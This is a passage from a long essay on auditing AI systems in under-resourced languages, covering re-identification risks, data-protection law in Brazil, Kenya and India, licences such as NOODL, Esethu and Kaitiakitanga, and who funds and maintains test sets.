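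A voice or face can still identify someone after names are removed, and the remaining labels can make identification easier. Swivuriso gives each speaker's sex and age range. Its 104 Tshivenda speakers contributed about 408 clips each on average, but those over 60 contributed only 296 in total, so one person may have recorded them all. Anyone who knew that an elderly neighbour had taken part could probably find her recordings.

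Speakers are easier to identify in a smaller community. Suppose a language has 3,000 speakers, and a dataset records sex, five age bands and ten villages. These labels make 100 combinations, with an average of 30 people in each. Adding ten types of occupation reduces the average to three. An auditor can use wider age bands, replace villages with regions and drop occupation, but relatives will still recognise a voice. For very small communities, it is usually better to keep the recordings private and publish the error counts.

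### What the law allows

Data-protection laws differ in how they treat the labels that auditors need. Brazil's 2018 general data protection law classes racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and biometric data as sensitive. Public or non-profit research bodies established in Brazil may use such data in studies without consent, but must anonymise it where possible. A university in São Paulo could therefore record the race of benefit claimants more easily than a consultancy in London. The law also lets the national data-protection authority audit automated decisions for discrimination when a company withholds information as a trade secret.

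Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 likewise treats ethnic origin and biometric data as sensitive. It exempts data used only for research if the published results don't identify anyone, a condition that a table of error rates would meet but a downloadable set of faces would not. Anyone who sends sensitive data abroad needs the person's consent and proof of safeguards, so an auditor who plans to use a foreign host should ask contributors for that consent at the start.

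India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for caste, religion or biometric data. It generally requires consent, with an exemption for research and statistics that follow official standards and don't lead to a decision about a particular person. The government issued rules in November 2025 and scheduled most of the act's duties to begin in May 2027. None of the three laws expressly permits anyone to collect sensitive data to test for bias, whereas the EU's AI Act permits developers of high-risk systems to do so. An auditor has to rely on consent or a research exemption, and a private firm may struggle to qualify for the exemption.

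### Whether it is safer not to collect

Some people argue that the best protection is never to record ethnicity, caste or religion, because nobody can steal, sell or seize a record that doesn't exist. They are right that every copy adds risk, and that a promise to use labels only for testing may not bind the next government or a company's next owner.

But the child-welfare model flagged indigenous children more often even without a label for them, and leaving labels out mainly stops anyone from measuring such gaps. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes developers who had decided not to check for bias at all because they had no ethical data for it. Both kinds of caution harm the people whom a system fails, because the failures go unmeasured.

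Auditors also need far less data than people who raise this objection assume. An audit may need only about 430 people from each group, whereas an operator that adds ethnicity to its main database labels everyone. The auditor can store the labels separately from the faces or voices, link the two with random numbers and delete the link after the audit. The objection is strongest when the audit is unlikely to change anything and someone powerful wants the list of labeled people.

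### A face test under an unfriendly government

A human-rights group may want to build a test set of an ethnic minority's faces in a country where the government distrusts that minority and has introduced face recognition. Whether the group should build it depends first on what the government uses the system for.

If the police use the face recognition software to follow members of the minority, the group shouldn't build the test set. A finding that the software often misidentifies them would give the vendor a reason to improve it, which would make the tracking more effective. Evidence about the police's legal authority and their search logs is more useful, as it was in Buenos Aires, and collecting it doesn't expose more people's faces.

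The case is different if people need a face check to collect a pension. Anyone the system fails to recognise loses money, so a more accurate system would help. The group could recruit 430 adults from the minority and 430 from the majority, and photograph each person twice to see whether the software matches the two pictures.

The government probably already has identity-card photographs of all the participants, so the pictures may add little to its power, though the ethnic labels could add more. The most dangerous record may be the list of people who helped a human-rights group investigate the state. Data-protection law may not protect that list, because governments often exempt their own security agencies, as India's act allows. The group should therefore explain the risk to participants, let a trusted local organisation witness consent without writing down names, and keep the photographs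 and labels encrypted in separate places outside the country.

Recruiting members of the minority who live abroad would reduce the danger, although officials could still threaten their relatives. It would also make the test less local, because emigrants may be younger than pensioners at home, and photographs taken in a Berlin studio won't look like ones taken with a cheap camera in a badly lit village office.

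The group must not publish the faces, and even a gated download would be hard to justify. It can publish its method and the error counts, and invite a second auditor to repeat the test in a secure room before the group deletes the photographs. After that, nobody will be able to check the result against the original data, but that is a smaller loss than a participant's arrest. The group must also run the software on its own computers. If the vendor supplies the government and insists that the group upload the photographs to the vendor's servers, the group should abandon the test and collect records of refused pensions instead.

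## Who controls shared datasets

A human-rights group that builds a small test set can decide alone who sees it. Larger datasets have more claimants. For example, speakers may provide their voices for a speech dataset while a university records them, a foundation funds the work, and a company wants the recordings for its next product. All of them may say the data is theirs, but they can mean different things by that, such as ownership, stewardship or sovereignty.

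Ownership means legal rights in a dataset, such as the copyright in its recordings. Stewardship is the job of controlling access, which an owner can delegate. Sovereignty is a political claim that a people or a state should have final authority over data about it, whoever owns the files.

The speaker in a recording often does not own the copyright. In her 2025 talk *The NOODL license*, the lawyer Melissa Omino explains that it belongs to whoever makes the recording. She also discusses JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website that Masakhane, a network of researchers, used for its work on African languages. Masakhane asked Omino's centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi whether it could use the texts. The answer was no, because an American organisation owned the translations and its copyright notice prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane then abandoned the dataset.

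Owning a dataset doesn't guarantee control of it. According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, the partners who collected recordings for WAXAL, a speech dataset in African languages, keep ownership of their recordings. But the whole collection is under an open licence, so the owners have given up control over most of the decisions a steward would make.

Communities, states and companies claim control of shared datasets on different grounds. A community points to the language it has kept alive, a state to its laws and its duty to the public, and a company to its contracts and the money it spent. If a company pays Santali speakers in India to make recordings for a government translation service, all three have a reasonable claim to control the recordings.

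### OCAP, CARE and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Indigenous peoples worked on this problem long before large language models existed. In 1998, First Nations in Canada drew up the principles now known as OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal information. It controls research from design to publication, and its members can get the data wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which helps a community enforce the other principles because one that holds the only copy can prevent misuse without suing anyone.

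The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance meant them to complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-documented, freely downloadable dataset can satisfy FAIR even if the people in it gain nothing and have no way to object. CARE is less specific than OCAP about where the files are kept. A community that follows OCAP strictly might make an auditor run the test on the community's own server, while one that follows CARE might let the auditor take a copy.

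A community needs a licence to specify what outsiders may do with a particular file, because neither set of principles does so. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wrote one. The Spinoff reports that in 2018 Te Hiku held a competition to collect recordings of spoken Māori and received hundreds of hours within ten days, enough to build a transcription app with a low error rate. Te Hiku then had to fend off corporations that wanted the recordings.

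Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship. The data holder looks after the data for the people it came from and lets others use it if those people benefit. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku's article on its work, connects guardianship and data sovereignty with Māori self-determination. Te Hiku rejected ordinary open licences. *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) quotes its fear that by "simply open sourcing our data and knowledge" Māori would help others to colonise them digitally.

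Te Hiku also wrote Kaitiakitanga licences for its software. The licences draw on tribal protocols, and the one for its speech-processing service forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori language collections (Kukutai, 2024). The ban on surveillance protects speakers from the misuse that makes face datasets dangerous. But the ban on collections could restrict auditors, who would need Te Hiku's permission to save the service's transcripts for a Māori test set.

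### The NOODL licence

Omino and Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, led the team that wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) for African datasets. They launched it in September 2024. Under an ordinary open licence, a student in Nairobi and a multinational company get the same data on the same terms. Okorie and Omino (2025) argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that this is unfair because the company already has the computers, money and staff to turn the data into a product first.

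They draw an analogy with *Blind SA*, a 2022 copyright case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court said that the law could not treat people with visual disabilities as though they had the same access to books as everyone else. The analogy is imperfect because the court was removing an obstacle for disadvantaged people, while NOODL adds one for advantaged people. Adding an obstacle can still be fair, but it needs a separate justification, since restricting rich users doesn't help poor ones unless the rich users give something of value in return.

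NOODL's terms depend on where users are. People in Africa and other developing countries (any country the World Bank doesn't class as high-income) get a free and irrevocable right to use, modify and share the data if they follow the terms. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from Omino's centre, CIPIT, defines such a user as a citizen and resident of a developing country. Okorie and Omino refer more loosely to users "in or from" these countries, so a Kenyan student in Berlin can't easily tell which terms apply.

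Every user must credit the dataset's makers. Under a share-alike clause, anyone who passes on a modified version must put it under NOODL or a compatible licence. CIPIT's *NOODL*, a page about the project, adds that users in developing countries must keep the data within developing countries, but the centre's longer summary seems to allow exports if the sender first checks where the recipient is.

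Users in high-income countries have the same duties and must also give something of value back to the people the data came from, which is called benefit sharing. The provider decides what it wants, and the user must deliver it before using the data. The benefit might be money, access to computers, training, or a place for the dataset's makers on the team that builds a product.

A user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the data, but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days. If a developing country becomes high-income, its users have five years to comply with the stricter terms. The provider gives no warranty that the data is accurate, so an auditor still has to check the transcripts.

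The experts disagree about the rules for commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and developing countries may sell what they make from the data only outside those countries, and CIPIT's summary gives the same rule. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. In her talk, Omino described a simpler scheme, with free use for African developers, Creative Commons terms for a Brazilian developer, and a negotiation for a company worth millions.

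The difference matters to a local start-up. Okorie and Omino tell an illustrative story in which a technology giant uses an open African dataset to build a translation tool that schools in Africa can't afford. Masana, one of the dataset's makers, has her own start-up, but if the restriction on sales applies, NOODL would stop her from selling those schools a cheaper tool. Revising the licence to state plainly that local sales are free would fix this and fit Okorie and Omino's argument much better.

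### DhoNam

The first dataset licensed under NOODL was DhoNam, a set of recordings in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya and northern Tanzania with 4.2 to 5 million speakers. It contains about 51 hours of speech from 59 adults who read sentences aloud into their phones in October and November 2025. *DhoNam* (Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 2025) reports that community representatives took part in workshops on intellectual property and helped choose the licence.

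That is more say than most contributors to speech datasets get. But CIPIT, which helped to run those discussions, had also helped to write NOODL, one of the licences discussed. The representatives may have had good reasons to prefer NOODL, but their choice would have been more convincing if an outside adviser had explained the licences to them.

DhoNam's terms don't quite match its licence, NOODL. Under NOODL, users in high-income countries must provide a benefit before they start. The DhoNam page only encourages them to form partnerships, and suggests language-learning apps, translation tools, scholarships and support for community businesses. A company that took the data and gave nothing back could cite the word "encouraged" in its defence. The page also forbids anyone to re-host or re-share the dataset, although NOODL lets users in developing countries share it with one another.

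A company that dislikes these terms can also use other data, so a provider can ask for a benefit only if its data is better than what users can get free. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* has 120 hours of Dholuo from 46 speakers, and people have checked 30 of those hours. It is on the same platform as DhoNam, under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights. WAXAL also includes Dholuo, and *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,777 people in five Kenyan languages, including Dholuo.

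These alternatives help auditors because no single steward can prevent a test in Dholuo. DhoNam itself could serve only for a rough check. It has 34 female and 25 male speakers, none over 60, so auditors can't use it to test whether a speech recogniser fails elderly people.

### Esethu

The South African company Lelapa AI modelled its Esethu licence on NOODL but set different limits. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence and its first dataset, ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight speakers.

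Anyone may use an Esethu dataset for research and other non-commercial work under standard Creative Commons terms, which require them to credit the source and share any adaptations under the same terms. Commercial users must request a separate licence. They pay a fee unless they are African, and the money must fund new data in isiXhosa or another African language. Lelapa also published a projection of how fast these fees could expand the dataset.

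Rajab and colleagues found it hard to define an African company. They decided that a company qualifies if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates outside the continent but its largest shareholding is African. A firm that Nigerians own and run from London would therefore qualify. A Nairobi subsidiary of an American company may also qualify, unless Lelapa looks at who owns the parent.

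The differences between the licences are easiest to see for particular users:

| User | Creative Commons BY | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| University in Kenya | Free | Free | Free for research |
| University in Germany | Free | Must provide a benefit first | Free for research |
| Start-up in Kenya | Free | Free, but accounts differ on where it may sell | Free, on request |
| Start-up in Brazil | Free | Free, but accounts differ on where it may sell | Pays a fee |
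| Large company in the United States | Free | Must provide a benefit first | Pays a fee |

All of these users must credit the makers, whichever licence applies.

Esethu seems the better fit for most audits because it mainly distinguishes research from business. Its weakness is that Lelapa keeps more discretion. Under the published terms, Lelapa "may permit" commercial use, so even an African firm has to ask for permission.

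### The case for open licences

*Swivuriso*, the South African speech dataset, was released under an ordinary open licence, Creative Commons BY, even though its makers included two people who know the alternatives well, Okorie and Lelapa AI co-founder Vukosi Marivate. Marivate and colleagues explain that they wanted openness, and that access restrictions hold back many researchers in poorer countries. They add that their choice exposed the shortcomings of standard licences for African data.

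Standard licences save users trouble. Suppose an auditor wants to test a chatbot in 15 languages, and each dataset has a different steward who must approve the terms. If each steward has an 80 percent chance of replying in time, the chance that all 15 will is only 3.5 percent (0.8 to the power of 15). With 15 open datasets, the auditor could start the same day. Okorie and Omino themselves worry that more kinds of licence will confuse people without legal training.

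Open datasets can also help speakers directly. If an American company uses free recordings to build a speech recogniser that understands Dholuo, a Dholuo-speaking farmer who can't read benefits, even if nobody in Kenya shares the profit. A Kenyan start-up can use the same recordings without asking permission.

Supporters of NOODL reply that the start-up may never get the chance. Tarkowski argues that a company with more computing power and money will reach the market first and can crowd out local developers before they have a product. Omino adds that large companies sell to governments, the customers local developers most need. She sees African developers ending up merely collecting data for others.

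Okorie and Omino's reasoning is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They base their stories on conversations with African developers between 2019 and 2024, and they don't trace a real product back to a real dataset. It would help to know how many local firms lost a contract to a foreign product that had used their own open data, and whether a benefit-sharing duty would have prevented those losses. It might not have, because a company that pays for its data can still win through its computing power.

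Creative Commons has conceded part of the criticism. In February 2026 it wrote that its licences, by design, can't prevent extractive reuse once material is open, and that funders often insist on CC BY or CC0, which leaves communities little room to choose. This admission carries some weight because Creative Commons has promoted these licences for 25 years. It suggests that funders should let grantees choose their licences, as Okorie and Omino ask, though it doesn't show that NOODL works.

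The case for openness is stronger for test sets than for training sets. A few hundred recordings can expose a speech recogniser's failures, but they add little to the thousands of hours a company uses for training. Other auditors also need to check the labels. The risk that developers will train on test data is a better reason for a steward to withhold it from them than lost income.

### One dataset, weak enforcement and China

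Tarkowski wrote the most detailed assessment of NOODL in April 2026 for Open Future, a European think tank. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned it, and Mozilla had also supported NOODL and DhoNam. Tarkowski thanks the licence's two designers for their help. He is plainly sympathetic, so he is unlikely to have exaggerated his criticisms.

Tarkowski found the NOODL licence in use on only one dataset, DhoNam, and calls it an experiment. NOODL's benefit sharing still lacked worked examples, so neither side could know what a fair offer would be. He doesn't think the number of users is the right measure of success, since the licence has at least opened a debate. That is reasonable for a proposal, but a community that relies on NOODL for income needs to know that someone will pay, and its use on one dataset isn't enough to show that.

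Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that once data is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone take them to court. A speech recogniser doesn't contain playable recordings, so the steward would have to infer from its behaviour that a company had trained it on DhoNam, and methods for detecting contamination are unreliable for this. If a platform requires users to log in, the steward at least has a list of their names.

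The 30-day rule weakens enforcement further. Suppose a provider asks for a benefit worth $20,000 and has a 10 percent chance of discovering a company that takes the data without asking. A company that pays only if caught would expect to pay $2,000, and if it pays within the 30 days, it also gets its rights back. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could raise the company's costs, but a small research centre can't count on either. Okorie and Omino suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for all AI developers who use other people's datasets.

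Tarkowski also objects to NOODL's use of the World Bank's high-income list to decide which users must offer a benefit. China has some of the world's largest AI companies, but it was not on the list when he wrote, so they were exempt. Chile is on the list, so a Chilean university laboratory that assesses public-sector models would have to offer a benefit that a large Chinese technology company would not. If the World Bank added China to the list, Chinese users would still have five years to comply.

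Any simple rule for who pays to use a dataset will produce odd results. During consultations on NOODL, people from Lelapa argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world, and Esethu does this. Chinese companies therefore have to pay, but so does a two-person start-up in Bolivia. A rule based on company revenue would fit the licence's reasoning better, since the concern is about access to computing power and money. Lawyers would then have to deal with subsidiaries, as they already do in tax law.

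### Using these licences for an audit

NOODL was written mainly with companies that train products on African data in mind. Its terms can also hinder audits, which use the same data for a different purpose.

A European auditor generally has to provide a benefit in return for using a NOODL dataset, because the duty depends on the user's country, not the purpose. DhoNam is a partial exception because its page only encourages a benefit, though the auditor should ask Maseno to confirm in writing that it is optional. A provider could also accept the published audit as the benefit, which seems fair if the audit shows Dholuo speakers whether a product works for them. European copyright law lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it, but it is far from clear that this covers running recordings through a company's speech recogniser.

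A European university would pay nothing to use an Esethu dataset, but a European consultancy doing a paid audit would probably count as a commercial user and owe a fee, even if it asked the same questions and published the same results.

An African auditor owes no benefit under NOODL but could still breach the licence. Testing a commercial speech recogniser normally means sending recordings to the vendor's computers, which are often in the United States or Europe. This may count as sharing the data outside the developing world, depending on how a court reads the clause. In ordinary Creative Commons licences, sharing means making material available to the public, so a private upload would probably not breach the clause. But DhoNam's users also promise not to re-share the dataset, and vendors sometimes keep what customers upload. A dataset provider who wants audits should expressly permit these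 uploads, on condition that the vendor deletes the recordings.

Companies face a similar problem when they test their own products. An American company checking its recogniser on DhoNam has the same duty as one training on it. Under Esethu, it would owe a fee. The company could then skip the test or use Mozilla's free recordings, and the speakers are the most likely to suffer. It makes more sense to charge for training and let companies test for free if they publish the results.

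A company might download the data for testing and quietly train on it. Keeping the test set hidden makes this harder. Charging companies for tests creates a conflict of interest, because a steward that depends on their fees may hesitate to embarrass its best customer.

A steward can also refuse an auditor. Under NOODL, it has little power over users in developing countries, whose rights are irrevocable while they keep to the terms, but it can stop an auditor from a rich country by asking for a benefit the auditor can't provide. Lelapa is freer to refuse commercial auditors, and it has an interest in the results because it has released its own isiXhosa speech recognisers. There is no sign that it has turned a critic away, but an auditor who wanted to compare those recognisers with a rival's would need Lelapa's data.

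Some refusals are justified. A community may not want anyone to help the police recognise its members' voices, and it shouldn't have to prove that the test would do harm. But it shouldn't be able to refuse because it expects a bad result. Justified and unjustified refusals are easier to tell apart when a steward publishes its grounds for refusal in advance, gives written reasons and lets somebody else hear appeals. The steward should also have no right to approve an audit before publication.

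### Who speaks for a language

Te Hiku Media could claim with some confidence to act for its speakers because it began as a tribal radio station more than 30 years ago and its listeners know where to take complaints. By contrast, DhoNam recorded about one in 80,000 of the millions of Dholuo speakers in Kenya and Tanzania. Its licence covers only recordings from Kenya, and Tanzanian speakers had no part in choosing it. The process for choosing the licence grew out of a pilot that Maseno University ran with the Mozilla Foundation to find alternatives to CC0.

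Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a discussion in which Omino distinguishes the language community, which keeps a language alive, from the data community, which makes a dataset. The distinction helps avoid overstating the data community's authority. The people who made DhoNam can decide what happens to their 51 hours of recordings. They can't forbid another Dholuo speaker to record herself for Mozilla or Google, and nobody should treat their choice as the decision of the Luo people.

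Esethu gives the community less control than its description suggests. Rajab and colleagues write that the native-speaking community keeps ownership, but under the published parts of the commercial agreement, all the proceeds go to one of the two parties to spend on more data, and isiXhosa's eight million native speakers have no vote. Esethu may be a good way to pay for datasets, but it leaves the decisions with the organisations that make them.

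Because elections among millions of speakers are unrealistic, the steward of a speech dataset could appoint a small panel to decide how the data is used. The panel would include contributors, teachers, people from each dialect area and someone from a group the system might harm, and the steward would replace some members every year. DhoNam, for example, has 36 speakers of the Milambo dialect and 23 of Nyanduat, so its panel would need people from both dialect areas. Collective control gives a community power over outsiders but can also give a few respected people power over everyone else, so individual contributors should be able to withdraw even when the panel approves a use.

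### When the steward runs the audited system

A government can claim to speak for everyone in the country, and it can pay for data in languages that no company finds profitable. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology oversees two data projects. AIKosh, which opened in March 2025, is a public platform where government bodies and others share datasets and models. Bhashini provides translation and speech tools for Indian languages, and gets some of its data by asking the public to contribute recordings and check translations. Other parts of government use these tools. For example, Bhashini makes the website of e-Shram, the national register of informal workers, available in 22 languages.

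An auditor might want to know whether a Santali-speaking labourer can understand e-Shram's questions about her work. The ministry that owns the translation tool may also own the platform that holds the best Santali test sentences. Its staff may have trained the tool on those sentences, and they would not welcome a bad result.

A steward in this position can hide a failure without falsifying anything. Suppose the tool gets 5 percent of sentences wrong in each of 20 languages and 30 percent wrong in each of two others. If the platform offers test sets for only the first 20, every auditor will find an error rate of 5 percent. With test sets for all 22, auditors would find an average of about 7.3 percent and see that the tool does much worse in two languages. The steward could say the missing sets were withheld for quality checks or privacy, and that might be true.

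A ministry can keep collecting and publishing training data, but a university consortium or an audit office with its own budget should hold a hidden test set and decide who may use it. The ministry should also list the datasets it withholds and give its reasons, so that auditors know what is missing. Where auditors can download open data and keep copies outside the government, it is harder for the ministry to withdraw a dataset after an awkward finding.

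Public platforms also depend on what departments choose to share. For example, a national platform would not have given auditors access to Telangana's Samagra Vedika unless a law required the state to contribute its records. Keeping data within India protects it from foreign companies, but gives an applicant who was refused a ration card no control over the state's record of her.

### Sovereignty over more than data

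Sovereignty was the main topic of conversation at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, Hellina Hailu Nigatu (2026) reports on a workshop she helped organise there. Participants argued that control over data is not enough, and that Africans also need a say over computing, cloud storage, research, policy, funding and profits. Nigatu calls merely including African languages in a large data-collection project "borderline theatrical" if their speakers have no social, political or economic part in it.

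The participants disagreed about how to depend less on the West. Some pointed to China and India, whose governments have invested heavily in AI and appear to be less dependent. Others replied that this path has harmed people and the environment, and that African researchers should be free to grow more slowly, guided by their own communities' values. There was also a call for African businesses to replace some of the Western money. The people who wrote NOODL had funding from Mozilla and Meta, so even the effort to control data has relied on foreign technology organisations.

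Nigatu adds that Western standards determine what counts as good data. She cites the African AI Atlas, a project that looked beyond the usual repositories and found 7.5 times more African data. An auditor who searches only Hugging Face may conclude that no local data exists when it is on a radio station's website. Some of this material will have gaps or poor sound, and the auditor still has to check whether it suits the test.

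The workshop's argument also applies to audits. A Kenyan group could own all the rights to a Dholuo test set and still be unable to test a speech recogniser if the vendor closed the group's account. It might also have to rent computing power from the company whose product it wanted to examine. But control over training data gives a community something to bargain with. A steward could require any company that trains on the community's recordings to let outsiders test the resulting product and publish what they find.

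## Who pays for datasets and their upkeep

A data steward can bargain with companies only while somebody pays its staff. Most funding for datasets outside the West comes as grants to build new ones, usually for training AI systems. Auditors need test sets, and somebody to correct, host and replace them after the grant ends.

### What a test set costs

The Open Data Institute's *Data institutions reducing costs and improving sustainability* finds that staff appear to make up most of the costs of organisations that look after data. Their work includes collecting and maintaining data, governance and dealing with communities.

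For example, a speech test could compare two groups of 430 people, recording each person for five minutes. Everyone would earn $13.50 an hour, roughly what Tattle paid contributors to its Hindi safety test. The $15,000 for the steward is an assumption.

| Part of the cost | Work | Amount | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | One hour each for 860 speakers, including consent | $11,600 | Once |
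| Annotation | Six hours of transcription for each of 72 hours of audio | $5,800 | Once |
| Checking | A second transcriber repeats a fifth of the work | $1,200 | Once |
| Renewal | Replacing a quarter of the recordings | $4,600 | Every year after the first |
| Hosting and governance | A part-time steward who runs the server, answers requests and handles withdrawals | $15,000 | Every year |

Over five years this comes to about $112,000, of which only a sixth is for building the test. The budget leaves out travel, equipment and university overheads, so a real project would cost more.

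Real grants are of a similar size. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries, had invested over $9 million, according to its former secretariat (Meridian Institute's *Lacuna Fund*). It has supported over 75 datasets, an average of about $120,000 per dataset if the two totals cover the same period.

Upkeep alone can cost more than that at Western salaries. OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning untidy data, needs $140,000 to $160,000 a year to pay one general-purpose developer. OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) reports that grants are increasingly unlikely to cover this, because funders prefer clearly defined technical work with milestones. People who maintain datasets have the same problem, because answering emails and correcting labels is ongoing work without milestones.

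Checking data is the easiest cost to cut, but cutting it can waste all the money spent on collection. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that Badr Abdullah of Saarland University trained on about 140 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language. Its word error rate never fell below 25 percent, while the same type of model got below 10 percent with 200 hours of Swahili. Some of the Kikuyu recordings had no text, and the letters ũ and ĩ were encoded in two different ways. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language barriers, thinks poor data is the most likely cause. Inconsistent encoding would also spoil an audit, because a scoring program that compares raw text will count a correct word as wrong if the test transcript and the recogniser encode ũ differently.

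Test sets are small compared with training sets, so cost doesn't explain why funders neglect them. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 hours of speech lowered the word error rate of one speech recogniser for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, only from 10.9 to 9.8 percent. For the price of a few of those extra hours, a funder could have started finding out which Rwandans' speech the recogniser transcribes poorly.

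### Why a test set ages

Language changes, and so do the facts that tests cover. If a government renames its ration scheme, an old test will count the new name as an error. AI systems change too. Short sentences read aloud were a fair test of dictation software, but they can't show whether a voice assistant follows a farmer who changes her mind halfway through a question. Tests also leak into training data, as FLORES did.

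Test sets also have to grow as systems improve, even if their recordings are still current. Suppose a recogniser fails for 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an auditor needs about 78 people from each group to detect the gap. If the recogniser improves over the next few years and the rates fall to 2 and 4 percent, the second group's failure rate is still double the first's, but the auditor now needs about 1,140 people from each group.

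CLEAR Global describes language benchmarks as "living systems, not static PDFs" and urges their makers to budget for maintenance, which it says includes version numbers, rules for submitting results, audit logs and training for regional contributors. Replacing questions adds a further cost, because the auditor has to run the old and new versions side by side at least once. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether a system's score changed because the system changed or because the new questions are harder.

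### The Lacuna Fund

The Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre started the Lacuna Fund in 2020. The Wellcome Trust and others joined later, and by 2023 the fund had received $9.4 million (Lacuna Fund, 2023). It paid researchers to make datasets on farming, climate, health and languages.

The money went mainly to training data. In 2023 the Lacuna Fund published an evaluation of how well it had enabled "representative and unbiased training datasets", and in March 2025 it announced 18 more datasets, which it described as being for training AI. Its stated aims did include maintenance, and Meridian Institute had also mentioned the lack of evaluation data for many languages. In its *Dataset Hosting and Documentation Guidance* (2024), the fund sensibly advised grantees to consider hosts that allow "strong sustainability planning", but planning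 doesn't itself cover the cost of hosting.

The fund had many donors, but a single American non-profit, the Meridian Institute, served as its secretariat. On 12 May 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, citing a shrinking supply of projects and the funding climate for US non-profits (Meridian Institute, 2025). In July the fund passed to institutions in Africa and Latin America, including the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS) in Nairobi, Chile's national AI centre, Masakhane and the University of Pretoria. At that point 44 of the datasets were on the fund's website (Lacuna Fund, 2025). The others may have been unfinished or hosted elsewhere.

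Nobody updates that website any more, and the Lacuna Fund promised to keep it online only until a replacement exists. The fund's *Data Catalog*, which the Pretoria group maintains, is labelled a prototype and takes its entries from a Google spreadsheet. In January 2026 the steering committee met in Nairobi to plan what would follow the fund's current strategy, which was nearing its end. Soy (2026), in *Advancing the AI Frontier in the Global South through Quality Datasets*, an account of the meeting for ACTS, calls for investment in people who can maintain datasets and manage long-term hosting, but reports no new money for this. The people running the fund are now much closer to its users, but their budget looks no more secure than Meridian's was.

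Private foundations have an advantage as funders because most of them don't sell AI systems. They have little to lose from a bad test result, unless they also funded the system that failed. Google.org is an exception because it is the charitable arm of a company whose products an auditor may want to test.

### LINGUA Africa

The Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub opened a newer grant programme, LINGUA Africa, in May 2026. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that more than 800 applications came from 64 countries, 85 percent of them from Africa. The 26 winners, announced in August, work on more than 50 languages. Five of the winning organisations are based outside Africa, in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

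Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggested limits of $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in computing credits per project for creating data. The limits were $100,000 of each for models and tools, including benchmarks, and $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in credits for putting language technology to use. It had no category for maintaining an existing dataset. The credits are for Microsoft's and Google's own cloud services, so they can't pay a Dinka speaker to check a transcript. Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants* says that one of the Hub's two funding models offers only computing.

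The whole programme is small. *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ 'LINGUA Africa Open Call' Initiative* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) puts it at more than $1 million. If the total was close to that, the average award was about $40,000.

None of the 26 project titles on Microsoft's list mentions a benchmark, a test set or an evaluation. Some projects may still produce useful test material. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, is adapting speech recognition to four Hausa dialects, and an auditor could use recordings labelled by dialect to see which speakers a commercial product recognises poorly. Makerere University in Uganda is recording speech about maternal and child health in five languages. But the programme expects all its projects to release openly licensed resources. That suits training data, but openly released test data could leak into the training data of the systems being tested. A better rule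 would let each project keep a small part of its recordings hidden, as Swivuriso did.

Microsoft and Google both sell systems that auditors could test with these recordings. Their funding doesn't prevent such audits, and they couldn't easily stop them when the data is open. They are more likely to influence what gets funded. A programme that offers the most money for new applications and the least for data will produce more systems to audit than ways to audit them.

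Donors can pay for testing when they choose to. Between September 2024 and March 2026, the Gates Foundation funded CLEAR Global and its partners for work that included benchmarks. A team at the University of British Columbia made one set of tests for text in African languages and another for speech, and other partners wrote farming questions in 12 African and Asian languages. In its report on the project, CLEAR Global also warns that some existing evaluation data contains outright errors. Correcting that data would be a good use of a small grant.

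### Chichewa radio in Malawi

Governments and development banks can spend far more than charities. In Malawi, the World Bank is leading a project, funded by the Gates Foundation, to bring Chichewa, which about 70 percent of the population speaks, into AI models. It launched the project in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). According to The Nation's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project*, the team has collected about 7,000 hours of Chichewa from radio programmes. MUBAS's 2025 workshop notice, *Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access in Malawi*, lists publishers, media houses and the National Statistical Office as partners.

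All of these accounts describe the collection as training data. According to ITWeb's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models*, the planned uses include voice and text chatbots for small farmers, support for health care and wider access to financial services. Radio recordings would be a poor test for any of these uses, because a farmer may be calling on a cheap phone beside a road. Five minutes of speech from each of 860 farmers would be much more useful to an auditor, and would total about 72 hours, or 1 percent of what the project has collected from radio.

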